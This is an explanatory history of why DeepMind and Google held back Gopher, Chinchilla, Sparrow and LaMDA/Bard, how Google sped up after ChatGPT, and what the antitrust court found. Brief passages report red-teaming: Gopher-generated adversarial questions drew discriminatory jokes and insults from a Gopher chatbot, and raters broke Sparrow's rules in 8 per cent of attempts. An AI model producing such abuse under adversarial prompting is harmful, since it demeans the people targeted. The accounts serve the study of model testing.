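DeepMind's language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3. DeepMind's documentation dates Gopher to December 2020, but the lab did not publish its results until a year later. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) reported in *Scaling Language Models* that Gopher beat earlier language models on about 81 per cent of the tasks where they could make a comparison. The paper has eighty authors, including Hassabis, so DeepMind was not neglecting language by then. In the documentation, DeepMind listed the intended users as "DeepMind researchers" and wrote, "We will not make this model available publicly."

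Researchers spent part of the year testing Gopher. In one conversation, they asked who had won the 2021 women's US Open, which ended that September. Gopher answered Naomi Osaka. The winner was Emma Raducanu, but the model was trained on text from 2020, which could not have included the result. Gopher also answered that South America had no French-speaking countries, got a famous equation wrong, and replied that it had no uncertainty about any of these answers.

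Turning Gopher into a chatbot had taken very little work. By default, it answered a question by continuing the text with something like a diary entry or blog post. When the researchers put a description of a polite, helpful assistant and a sample conversation in front of each exchange, Gopher conversed reasonably well. They also trained a second version on dialogue, but in 1,400 comparisons people showed no preference for it.

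Larger models in the Gopher family gave more toxic replies to toxic prompts, but they were also better at recognising toxic text. When the prompt included a description of a polite chatbot, toxicity no longer rose with model size. A separate team then used Gopher to generate hostile questions for a chatbot version of Gopher, which responded with discriminatory jokes and insults. Its replies sometimes included a statement that it was ignoring an instruction, before it did so.

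DeepMind published other papers alongside this one. One described a model with only 7 billion parameters that looked up relevant passages as it worked and matched GPT-3. In another, Laura Weidinger and colleagues classified the harms that language models might cause, and Rae and colleagues referred readers to that work for the dangers particular to dialogue. A lab worried about either external harm or its own reputation would be expected to publish a catalogue of risks with its model.

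In the Gopher paper, Rae and colleagues argued that developers could often deal with harms better after the main training than during it, through further training, monitoring and "controlled or staged release strategies". Training a large model is expensive, so labs do it rarely and mistakes made at that stage take a long time to correct, while later fixes are quick. This is an argument for releasing a model carefully to a few people and learning from the results. DeepMind instead kept Gopher to its own researchers. Because its own paper had recommended limited release as a way to deal with harms, fear of harm does not fully explain that decision.

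### Chinchilla

In March 2022, DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which changed how the industry trained its models. The paper examined how a lab with a fixed amount of computing power should divide it between a bigger model and more training text. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They concluded that model size and training text should grow in proportion, so a lab that doubles the size of its model should also double the text. Most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

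As a rule of thumb, this means about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. If D = 20N, this is 120N², so the best number of parameters for a budget of C operations is √(C/120). Gopher had used about 5 × 10²³ operations, which gives 65 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. DeepMind built Chinchilla, a model close to those figures.

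| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 1 | 20 |
| Approximate training operations | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher. It was also much cheaper to run because it had a quarter of the parameters, which makes running cost a weaker explanation for DeepMind's caution, though still a possible one. The Chinchilla rule addresses a research problem: it gives the best model for a training budget but ignores the cost of answering users afterwards. A company planning to serve millions of people would have wanted a smaller model. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, developers now deliberately train small models on far more text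 than the rule suggests, to make them cheap to use.

DeepMind did not release Chinchilla, but it published the method for building it. Hassabis told TIME that the lab's ethics board had discussed whether publishing would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies might use the method to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. One reason they went ahead was that "we weren't the only people to know". The method was very valuable to competitors, so DeepMind would have had good reason to keep it secret if it had been trying to protect Alphabet's lead. The decision is evidence that commercial advantage did not determine the lab's choices in early 2022. It also shows that the lab could set aside safety concerns once it thought its restraint would make little difference.

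### Sparrow

Two months before ChatGPT appeared, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) presented Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla to answer questions and show its evidence. The researchers broke good behaviour into 23 short rules that a person could check one at a time. Sparrow was not to make threats, use stereotypes, offer financial advice, or claim to have feelings or a human identity. The researchers took most of the rules from published work on the harms of language models and consulted an in-house legal expert on those about legal, medical and financial advice.

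DeepMind trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the general method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Paid raters read unfinished conversations and chose the best of several replies, and the researchers used these choices to train a model that predicted which replies people would prefer. Raters also tried to talk Sparrow into breaking a single rule and recorded whether they had succeeded. The researchers used these records to train a second model, which estimated the chance that Sparrow had broken a rule. They then adjusted Sparrow by trial and error towards replies that scored well on both models.

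Like LaMDA, the best version ranked several candidate replies before answering. It wrote four unaided and four more based on web pages that it found with two Google searches, and chose the one with the highest score:

score = eᴾ / (eᴾ + eᴬ) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the reply's predicted popularity with raters and A is the average popularity, so the first part is one half for an average reply and approaches 1 for a very popular one. Each r is the estimated chance that the reply follows one of the n rules, and the second part is the geometric mean of these chances. With 23 rules, a reply that is almost certain to break one (r = 0.01) and sure to follow the rest loses only 18 per cent of its score, so a popular reply could break a rule and still score highest.

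When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78 per cent of the time. People trying to make it break a particular rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. The training helped with most rules but not those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these, partly to spare the raters distress. Sparrow could also find web pages that seemed to support bad advice or a stereotype, because the researchers had not blocked online forums. The training made some biases between social groups worse.

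It is hard to judge from these figures whether Sparrow was ready. The 8 per cent comes from people who were trying to make it fail. Ordinary users would have seen fewer failures, but a public launch would also have attracted far more people trying to do the same. More than a fifth of the answers with evidence failed the raters' check, which is a lot for a system meant to supply facts, though ChatGPT came out without citing any sources. Glaese and colleagues wrote that their rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". They wrote this before OpenAI had embarrassed its rivals, so it is better evidence that DeepMind had real doubts about quality than anything its executives said later. They also said that they had chosen the rules to test a method and had not tried to make them complete, so Sparrow was unready partly because they had not been trying to build a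 product.

Sparrow also makes DeepMind a less independent test of the innovator's dilemma. Sparrow answered questions directly and displayed a passage from a web page that Google Search had found, so its success could have drawn users away from Alphabet's search advertisements.

### The planned private beta

Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind was considering releasing Sparrow in a "private beta", a limited trial for invited users, in 2023. He said the lab was taking its time to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. Sparrow had already been citing sources since September, so he presumably meant that it did not yet do so reliably enough, which would fit the 78 per cent figure.

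The trial was still planned in March 2023, when Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported plans for a wider release that year. Hassabis said that developers should study their systems scientifically before releasing them. He was vaguer in an interview hosted by CBMM, a research centre at MIT, saying that they were still considering what the product had to be able to do before it went public. The interviewer noted that Hassabis was not yet allowed to speak openly about Google's rival to ChatGPT, which, if true, meant that the decision to release it was no longer his alone.

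Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, in April 2023, and the combined lab concentrated on a new family of models called Gemini. Sparrow never became a public product.

### DeepMind's reasons for waiting

Hassabis's best-known warning appeared in the TIME profile. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, and he compared some of his competitors to experimenters who did not realise they were holding dangerous material. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, dates the interview to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. The warning should therefore be taken seriously, even though it was published after ChatGPT had become famous and could be read as an excuse for falling behind. His explanation for Sparrow's delay deserves less weight, because he compared Sparrow with ChatGPT and so must have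 been speaking after the launch.

Tests of Gopher and Sparrow from before ChatGPT's release also support the worries about toxic and false statements. These worries do not fully explain the slow release. The Decoder pointed out in January 2023 that DeepMind had until then worked mostly as a research institute.

Another reason was doubt about the technology. DeepMind had made its name with systems that learned to play games, above all AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. According to the publisher's description of Mallaby's (2026) biography, *The infinity machine*, DeepMind never saw large language models as the only path to AGI, and ChatGPT's success surprised it. *Book review*, posted about the biography on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mallaby's account that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer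 concludes that in about 2019 DeepMind underestimated the value of simply making models bigger, and fell behind for a while as a result.

Hassabis more or less admitted this in the interview hosted by CBMM. He said his "research soul" was a little disappointed that the answer had turned out to be more computing power and data, though he accepted that this gave the best results. The remark is believable because it does him no particular credit. But doubt about language models cannot explain the whole delay. DeepMind had trained a language model larger than GPT-3 by the end of 2020 and spent the next two years improving on it. Its leaders thought language models were worth studying well before they thought the public would want to use them.

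A preference for science is harder to separate from caution, because a scientist who wants to understand a system before releasing it has both motives. eWeek's *Google's Hassabis* reports that Demis Hassabis said research labs had abilities similar to ChatGPT's before OpenAI turned them into a product. TelecomLive's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer* reports that he also said he would have liked to keep AI in the lab longer, but found himself in a "ferocious, consumer-facing commercial race".

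Mallaby's biography is a good source on Hassabis's thinking. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. That reliance on Hassabis is also a reason for caution, since he might like to present himself as a scientist whom others dragged into a race. But Mallaby does not always flatter him, and told Axios that critics see Hassabis as so consumed with winning that it distorts DeepMind's mission.

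The biography also describes how quickly DeepMind's earlier restraint ended. Once the public had taken to ChatGPT, Mallaby writes, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime." Hassabis may well have meant what he said about caution, but before ChatGPT, DeepMind had lost little by waiting, because Google paid its bills and no rival had a chatbot with a mass following.

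### From withholding models to withholding papers

Hassabis had already told TIME that the field might have to stop publishing everything. He complained of "freeloaders", including nation states, who read other labs' research without contributing any. He was worried partly about dangerous knowledge and partly about fairness between competitors.

Some outsiders hoped that DeepMind was keeping quiet for safety reasons. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the lab for avoiding hype and, its author suspected, for leaving some research unpublished, because openness would feed an arms race. The author acknowledged that DeepMind might simply have worked less on language models and had results that were harder to hype.

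The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back research for competitive reasons. It had spoken to seven current and former scientists at the lab, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to the summary in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), some papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals before publishing. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* connected the new rules with the 2017 transformer paper, which had given OpenAI the basis for its own models.

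ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers blocked some papers altogether, including those that contained sensitive information about Gemini or made it look bad beside its competitors. Managers also stopped some work on weaknesses in other companies' systems because it might seem hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says these systems included OpenAI's models. One researcher called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and some researchers left because of it.

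Google DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The acknowledgement confirms the change, though not every case the researchers described. This confirmation matters because people who have left a company over a policy are not neutral witnesses to it.

Safety could justify some of this secrecy. A six-month delay gives a dangerous technique less time to spread, whatever the reason for it, and a paper on a weakness in a chatbot might help attackers. But withholding a comparison unfavourable to Gemini makes nobody safer. Publishing research on the weaknesses of rival systems could also help their makers fix them, and the reported objection to publication was about how it would look.

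In 2022 DeepMind published Chinchilla's training method but did not release the model. By 2025 it had reversed this practice, releasing Gemini models to the public and withholding some of the research behind them. DeepMind had no product of its own to protect when it held back Gopher and Sparrow, so the later secrecy does not prove that the earlier caution was also commercial. If anything, the contrast counts in the lab's favour, because in 2022 it published research its rivals could use, and it began protecting such research once it had a product in a competitive market.

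DeepMind used to gain roughly 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by 2026 it was gaining only about two, according to figures from the data company Zeki in Fortune (2026). Zeki's researchers suggested that the tighter publication rules had weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The decline roughly coincided with the policy change, but that does not show that one caused the other, especially since Anthropic and Meta were competing for the same people.

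Fortune (2026) reported that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, cites two people familiar with his thinking who said that nobody had forced him out. He had gradually handed Gemini over to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who, like Hassabis, co-wrote the Gopher and Sparrow papers. Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab without the chief executive title and reports to Sundar Pichai, who is also responsible for Google's search business.

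## Google's reversal after ChatGPT

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public 111 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a model whose builders had tried and failed to get it into a public demo. In that time, Google relaxed its rules for releasing AI. Its employees were still reporting the kinds of fault it had given as reasons to wait, so any explanation of the earlier delay has to account for why Google changed its rules anyway.

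### December 2022

At a company-wide meeting in early December, one of the most popular questions from employees was whether ChatGPT was "a missed opportunity", given how long Google had had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and therefore moved more conservatively, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) reposted. Billions of people relied on Google Search, while ChatGPT had just passed a million users. Dean also said the technology was not ready for a broad release, because a chatbot that is unsure of an answer may make one up, such as that elephants lay the largest eggs. Gizmodo took the executives to mean that Google would not rush to release its models.

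Google's leaders were changing course at about the same time. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) says Sundar Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. One Friday afternoon Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told four employees to redo the slides they had spent weeks preparing for an executive meeting on product safety. The company's whole agenda had changed in nine days. Counted from ChatGPT's release, the nine days ended on 9 December, at the end of the week in which Dean had defended the company's caution. Dean's answer may not have been misleading, since he had also told employees that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products".

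Later that month the *New York Times* reported that management had declared a "code red". According to 9to5Google's summary of the report, *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups and was moving teams onto new AI products. Kahn (2023), in *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*, notes that Pichai has since denied issuing a code red but agrees that he asked teams "to move with urgency".

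Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also returned. They had given up their daily roles in 2019 but still controlled a majority of shareholder votes. At Pichai's invitation, they met executives several times in December, approved plans for AI products and suggested ways to add chatbot features to the search engine, according to a *New York Times* article that Deccan Herald carried. Walker told Kahn that they had come back because the technology excited them. Alphabet's shares fell 12 per cent between ChatGPT's release and New Year.

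### Bard's launch

Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of the Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, according to Fast Company Middle East's *What Google’s ChatGPT scare tells us about the company* (2023). Selected testers would try Bard first. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, promised that Bard's answers would meet "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness".

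A sample answer published with the announcement of Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, which a telescope on Earth had taken in 2004. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value within 48 hours of journalists reporting the mistake, by Kahn's account. This suggests that Dean had been right to worry about Google's reputation, although some investors may have been reacting to Microsoft's progress that week. Waiting had also cost Alphabet money. The company was worth more than $1.2 trillion in mid-December, so the 12 per cent fall before New Year came to more than $140 billion, though ChatGPT was only one of the reasons for it.

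Google had given the Bard team 100 days to build a rival to ChatGPT, Quartz reports. The team's leader, Sissie Hsiao, described the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast". Early prototypes produced "comically bad" racial stereotypes, according to Android Authority. To improve the answers, Google hired contractors to rate them. One said raters sometimes had as little as five minutes to judge a detailed answer on a subject such as the origins of the American Civil War. Google replied that these ratings were one of many sources of data it used to train and test Bard.

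Employees who tried Bard before its release often criticized it harshly. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation also published by Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third found that its scuba-diving tips could kill. In February, nearly 7,000 employees saw a colleague's note that read "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch".

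Google opened a waiting list for Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Pichai told employees in a memo, "Things will go wrong." About 80,000 employees had tested Bard by then, and the company had invited 10,000 outside testers, according to Fortune (2023). Bard's website had 142.6 million visits in June, compared with 1.8 billion for ChatGPT. The European Union and Brazil got access to Bard in July.

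### What changed in the release process

In January 2023 the *New York Times* described a slide presentation that set out Google's plans to unveil more than 20 products that year. A fast track called the "Green Lane" would push the employees who checked new AI for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* (2023) described it as a proposal to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms. Product teams would also find ways to review their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase".

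Google's ethics reviews had been looser than its public statements suggested. Two employees told Bloomberg that the reviews were almost entirely voluntary for products, apart from cloud services and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. A Google spokesman told the *Washington Post* that the company had run a "comprehensive review process" since 2018 and had done hundreds of reviews. Both accounts could be true if product teams requested those reviews voluntarily.

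The more powerful check was probably the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives that included Dean and Walker. It met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended and later told her staff that Walker had said, "This is the company priority," followed by "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She added that some executives had said they would maintain safety standards. The quotations are Gennai's recollection of Walker's words, which the *New York Times* heard in a recording of her account. Its article also ran in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

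Gennai then told her group where it might compromise. Google scored products in several categories before release, and Bloomberg reported that engineers still had to reach 100 per cent in some categories, including child safety. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough, instead of 99. It is unclear what an 85 per cent score would have meant for users, and some employees already thought the scoring was largely for show.

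The best-documented conflict was over Bard itself. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended that Google block the launch because they believed the chatbot was not ready. People familiar with the process said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She answered that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms", and that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead. She had sent the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch. Her explanation implies that the reviewers' opinion on whether to launch did not belong in the document. Calling Bard an experiment therefore warned users and also limited what the reviewers could say.

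Google's push for speed also affected legal review and research publishing. The Information reported that managers told Bard's staff to work at "Bard speed", which meant a legal review could be finished in a day and a feature that once took a quarter might take a week. In February, Dean told researchers to stop sharing papers until the company had turned the work into products, according to the *Washington Post*'s *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023). Reports of similar restrictions at Google DeepMind came two years later.

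On 20 April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the research group that Dean had run. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) called the merger the latest move to keep from falling behind. Brain's researchers had followed their own interests, while DeepMind's took more direction from the top. Demis Hassabis, who had recently urged competitors not to move fast and break things, became head of the combined lab. He wrote in the announcement (Google DeepMind, 2023) that the lab needed "greater speed" and simpler decisions, though he also promised to build AI safely. Pichai later compared the merger to combining Stanford and MIT into one department.

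Much of this account comes from anonymous employees, and people who objected to the launch had more reason to talk to reporters. But reporters also saw slides and screenshots and heard a recording, and Google mostly disputed what the events meant. The company said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. Some employees agreed that Google had done enough testing and thought Bard was safer than its competitors. One called a list of about 20 policy priorities for Bard "reasonably clear and relatively robust".

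### The safeguards that stayed

Google still released Bard more cautiously than OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) described several of the limits and gave an example in which Bard got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong.

- A label told users that Bard was an experiment and would not always be right. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders hoped the public would forgive the faults of a product with that name.
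- A waiting list let Google add users gradually, beginning with two countries.
- A cap on the number of exchanges in each conversation was meant to keep Bard helpful and on topic.
- Bard used a much smaller version of LaMDA. Pichai's stated reason was that it needed less computing power and could therefore serve more people. It is doubtful whether this made Bard safer, since the LaMDA researchers had found that size had little effect on safety either way.
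- Google kept Bard separate from its search engine and called it "complementary" to Search. A "Google it" button sent users there to check an answer.

Google's managers insisted that Bard was separate from Search. Jack Krawczyk, who led Bard, told employees that it was "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). He told Kahn that Search was like a telescope and Bard was like a mirror, for developing ideas that a user already had. But Pichai had announced AI features for Search on the same day as Bard, and Google began testing AI-written answers in Search in May.

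In the January presentation, Google had also set a higher standard for Search than for its other products. Factual accuracy and safety were priorities for a planned demonstration of chatbot search, while in other products Google would try to curb toxic, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it.

### What an explanation has to fit

Google reversed course after a competitor's success, and there is no sign that it had solved the problem of false answers by then. Dean described the problem in December, and in July Krawczyk said it was still far from solved. Krawczyk had wanted to use LaMDA in Google Assistant since at least 2022, but he and his colleagues did not know whether people would accept confident-sounding but wrong answers. He told Kahn that they were waiting for a signal that the public was ready and began to see one in the autumn of 2022.

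Google's new urgency extended beyond chatbots. The products in the January presentation included a wallpaper maker for Pixel phones and an app for viewing shoes in 3D, neither of which could plausibly replace a search engine or do much harm. The presentation listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks. All three could lead to lawsuits against Google, though copyright and privacy violations also hurt other people.

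Outsiders and former insiders disagreed about why Google had been slow to release its models. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had left Google in 2022, told the *Post* that the company had been unwilling to undermine its existing revenue, and not cautious at all. He knew the company well but had launched a competing chatbot that week. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, called Google's situation "a classic innovator's dilemma", while an analyst named Bajarin told Fast Company Middle East that Google was a mature company with real concerns about safety.

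According to Alba and Nylen, the US Justice Department argued at the antitrust trial that Google could not have moved so fast unless it had been holding back. The court later made its own finding on Bard's timing. Google's speed shows that it had much of the technology ready, but doesn't explain why the company had not used it.

### Whether the lower bar lasted

Google soon made public promises that outsiders could use to judge its later releases. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish a report with every major public model more powerful than the best then available. Each report was to cover the model's important limitations and its safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them. Google made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

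In late March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the White House promise almost certainly covered the model. A Google spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming", but it had not appeared a week later. Google did not answer when they asked whether the British or American AI safety institute had tested the model, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

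Because the report was late, people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro before outsiders could check what Google had found. The delay does not mean that Google skipped the tests or that the model was unsafe. With LaMDA, Google had instead published a long paper of test results and kept the model to itself. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that companies unable to keep even these voluntary promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly".

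The dispute is weaker evidence that the compromises of 2023 had become permanent, because it concerned what Google had promised to tell the public rather than how well a product had to score before release. Other companies had slipped too. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research weeks after releasing the product, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too thin. The Trump administration, meanwhile, wanted lighter regulation and had rescinded a Biden-era order on AI. Google may therefore have been following the rest of the industry by 2025, whatever had first made it hurry.

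There is better evidence that Google's faster decision-making lasted. In a May 2026 interview summarised by PPC Land (2026), Pichai said he had set up and run weekly AI product reviews, to which teams had to bring anything they were shipping to users. He wanted the company to decide faster because he thought speed usually mattered more than what was decided. In its latest report on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes its safeguards as "fully embedded" in product development and says it combines automated attacks on its models with human oversight. Both accounts come from the company, and neither gives the scores a product now needs before Google will release it.

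## What the antitrust court found about Google's delay

In October 2020 the US Department of Justice and eleven states sued Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in internet search. A ten-week trial followed in autumn 2023. American antitrust law allows a company to dominate a market by having the better product, but forbids it to stay dominant by shutting rivals out. The plaintiffs said Google had shut rivals out by paying Apple, phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers more than $20 billion a year, mostly to make its search engine the default. Because people search for free, the plaintiffs could not show that users had paid too much, so they argued that competition would have given users a better search engine. It therefore mattered whether Google had kept a chatbot from the public, and its executives had to explain the delay under oath.

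### The Justice Department's theory

The department's economic expert, Michael Whinston, started, as Arrow had, with what a dominant company gains by improving its product. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), Whinston testified that the default contracts reduced this gain for Google because users who stick with the default are unlikely to leave if quality slips, and because rivals that cannot reach users have less to offer them.

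Suppose an improvement costs a company 10 (the numbers are invented). If the company would lose 25 in profit to its rivals by doing nothing, it will make the improvement. If default settings keep most of its users in place, so that it would lose only 5, it will not. In the second case the company has no reason to hurry, even though the new product would not cannibalise its existing business.

To show that pressure made a difference, the department compared how Google had behaved with and without it:

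| When | Pressure on Google | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Microsoft launched its search engine, Bing, and improved it quickly | An urgent "Code Orange" programme to improve search, and a redesign that slightly reduced revenue |
| 2019 | DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, promoted its privacy, but Google had no evidence of losing searches to it | Google did not adopt its staff's proposals for more private search |
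| 2020 | European regulators made Android phones ask users to choose a search engine | Extra engineers and new features for Europe, such as better sports highlights and local content |
| February 2023 | Microsoft was about to add ChatGPT's technology to Bing | Google announced Bard a day earlier |

Google's response to Bing is the closest precedent for Bard. Soon after Bing's launch, Google's staff wrote in a strategy presentation that many more innovations in search quality were "waiting to get out", and added, "Get them out." About six months later, the chief executive reported to the board that the rate of improvement had risen significantly and that competition was "good for Google, really!" These documents show that Google had unused improvements in search more than a decade before ChatGPT, and that a competitor's launch could prompt Google to release them.

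The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2024) says that Google let its search engine get worse when it was not under such pressure. The average time it took to load results grew by about half a second between 2011 and 2020. According to the brief, Google did nothing about this until years after its results had become much slower than Bing's.

The clearest case of Google holding back a product to protect revenue did not involve AI. In 2019, employees proposed a private version of the search engine with its own web address. Prabhakar Raghavan, who later became head of search, first wanted to know whether DuckDuckGo was taking searches from Google. He could not recall any study that followed, and Google did not build the private version. Raghavan testified that one reason was the risk of losing billions of dollars in revenue if people used it.

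In its proposed finding, the department said that Google launched Bard when it did because it saw Microsoft's announcement coming, citing evidence from Elizabeth Reid, a Google search executive. "Competitive pressure forced Google to modify its business plans," the department concluded. Google had only announced Bard at that point, and the public launch came later.

The proposed finding does not cover Google's motive for waiting, and it would also be true if Google had held its chatbot back because the answers were unreliable. In court, the department's lawyers went further and argued that Google had been afraid of losing its search monopoly, Alba and Nylen reported.

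That argument fitted awkwardly with another part of the department's case. To prove that Google had a monopoly, the plaintiffs had to define the market it monopolised, and they argued that generative AI was not a reasonable substitute for a search engine. If so, it is less obvious why Google would have feared a chatbot. The two positions can be reconciled, because a product that cannot replace search today might do so after a few years of improvement, as in Christensen's theory, but this requires Google's managers to have looked further ahead than Seagate's did. The department made a similar argument about Branch, a start-up whose software searched inside phone apps, saying that it was not a general search engine but could still have weakened Google's hold on the market.

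### Google's answer

Raghavan gave Google's main explanation for the delay. He testified that the company had held back its chatbot technology because of problems with factuality (whether the answers were true) and toxicity (whether they were offensive or abusive).

His testimony deserves more weight than the explanations Google's leaders have given on podcasts and at conferences, because he was under oath and the other side could cross-examine him. It also agrees with what Google's researchers had written about LaMDA before ChatGPT existed. But it is as ambiguous about motive as Hennessy's remark about wrong and toxic answers, and does not explain why the same faults did not stop the launch in 2023.

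Raghavan's evidence about private search shows that revenue could affect his decisions about a product that nobody considered dangerous. This does not establish that revenue also decided what happened to the chatbot. In another email, from 2018, when a finance executive was pressing for a more aggressive advertising revenue plan, Raghavan objected that engineers wanted to quit because they thought Google paid "lip service to the user experience". The next year Ben Gomes, then head of search, worried that his division was "getting too close to the money". These emails show that commercial pressure reached Google's search teams just before Meena was finished, and that some of the people in charge resisted it.

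Pandu Nayak, a senior search engineer at Google, gave a more ordinary reason why a company might stop short of the best possible product. He said that processing more user data improves Google's results, but each addition helps less than the last while the cost and time of processing keep rising, so Google looks for a "sweet spot" and stops there. The department used this testimony against Google. Whinston argued that the right stopping point depends on competition, because a company that could lose customers may need an improvement that would not be worth its cost to a monopolist. The argument also applies to chatbots, though Nayak was not discussing them. A chatbot was expensive to run and likely to embarrass the company, and until ChatGPT appeared, Google had little to lose by not releasing one.

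Google's executives also testified that the company innovates because of its culture, regardless of what its rivals do. The department responded with a November 2019 email in which Google planned a series of "positive innovation-focused moments" for the period before antitrust enforcers filed their complaint. If Google could time launches to impress regulators, its release dates did not depend only on when products were ready.

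No document quoted in these parts of the department's filings shows an executive ordering staff to hold LaMDA back to protect advertising, but this is weak evidence that nobody gave such an order. The department alleged that from September 2008 Google deleted many internal chats after 24 hours by default, and that it changed this only about fifteen years later, after the plaintiffs said they would seek sanctions. That period covers all the years in which LaMDA's builders were asking for a launch. The department also said that Google trained employees to avoid words that might matter in an antitrust case.

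### Judge Mehta's findings

Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the case without a jury, ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had broken antitrust law. In finding 112, which discusses Google's chatbot Bard, he called generative AI "perhaps the clearest example of competition advancing search quality". In his legal analysis, he rejected the plaintiffs' broader claim that Google had stopped innovating. He found little evidence that it had held back new technology, and named Bard as the "one notable exception".

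The Justice Department won on the narrow question of timing. Mehta accepted that a competitor had prompted Google to act. In his exception, he treated Bard as technology that Google had but was not using, though he did not decide why Google had not used it.

The judge did not need to decide why Google had delayed. To prove illegal monopolisation, the plaintiffs had to show that Google had monopoly power and had kept it through conduct that shut out rivals, in this case its default contracts. Those contracts would have been just as illegal if Google had kept LaMDA private purely out of concern for the public, and a wish to protect advertising revenue would not by itself have broken the law. The opinion therefore neither confirms nor rejects the department's account of Google's motive.

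Mehta's rejection of the broader claim narrows the possible explanations. If Google had been slow with the chatbot only because it was a comfortable monopolist, or because too many people could block a launch, we would expect a longer list of shelved products. The chatbot was an exception, which suggests that something about chatbots in particular made Google hesitate. Unlike most improvements to search, they might reduce the number of people clicking on advertisements, and they made things up. The opinion gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

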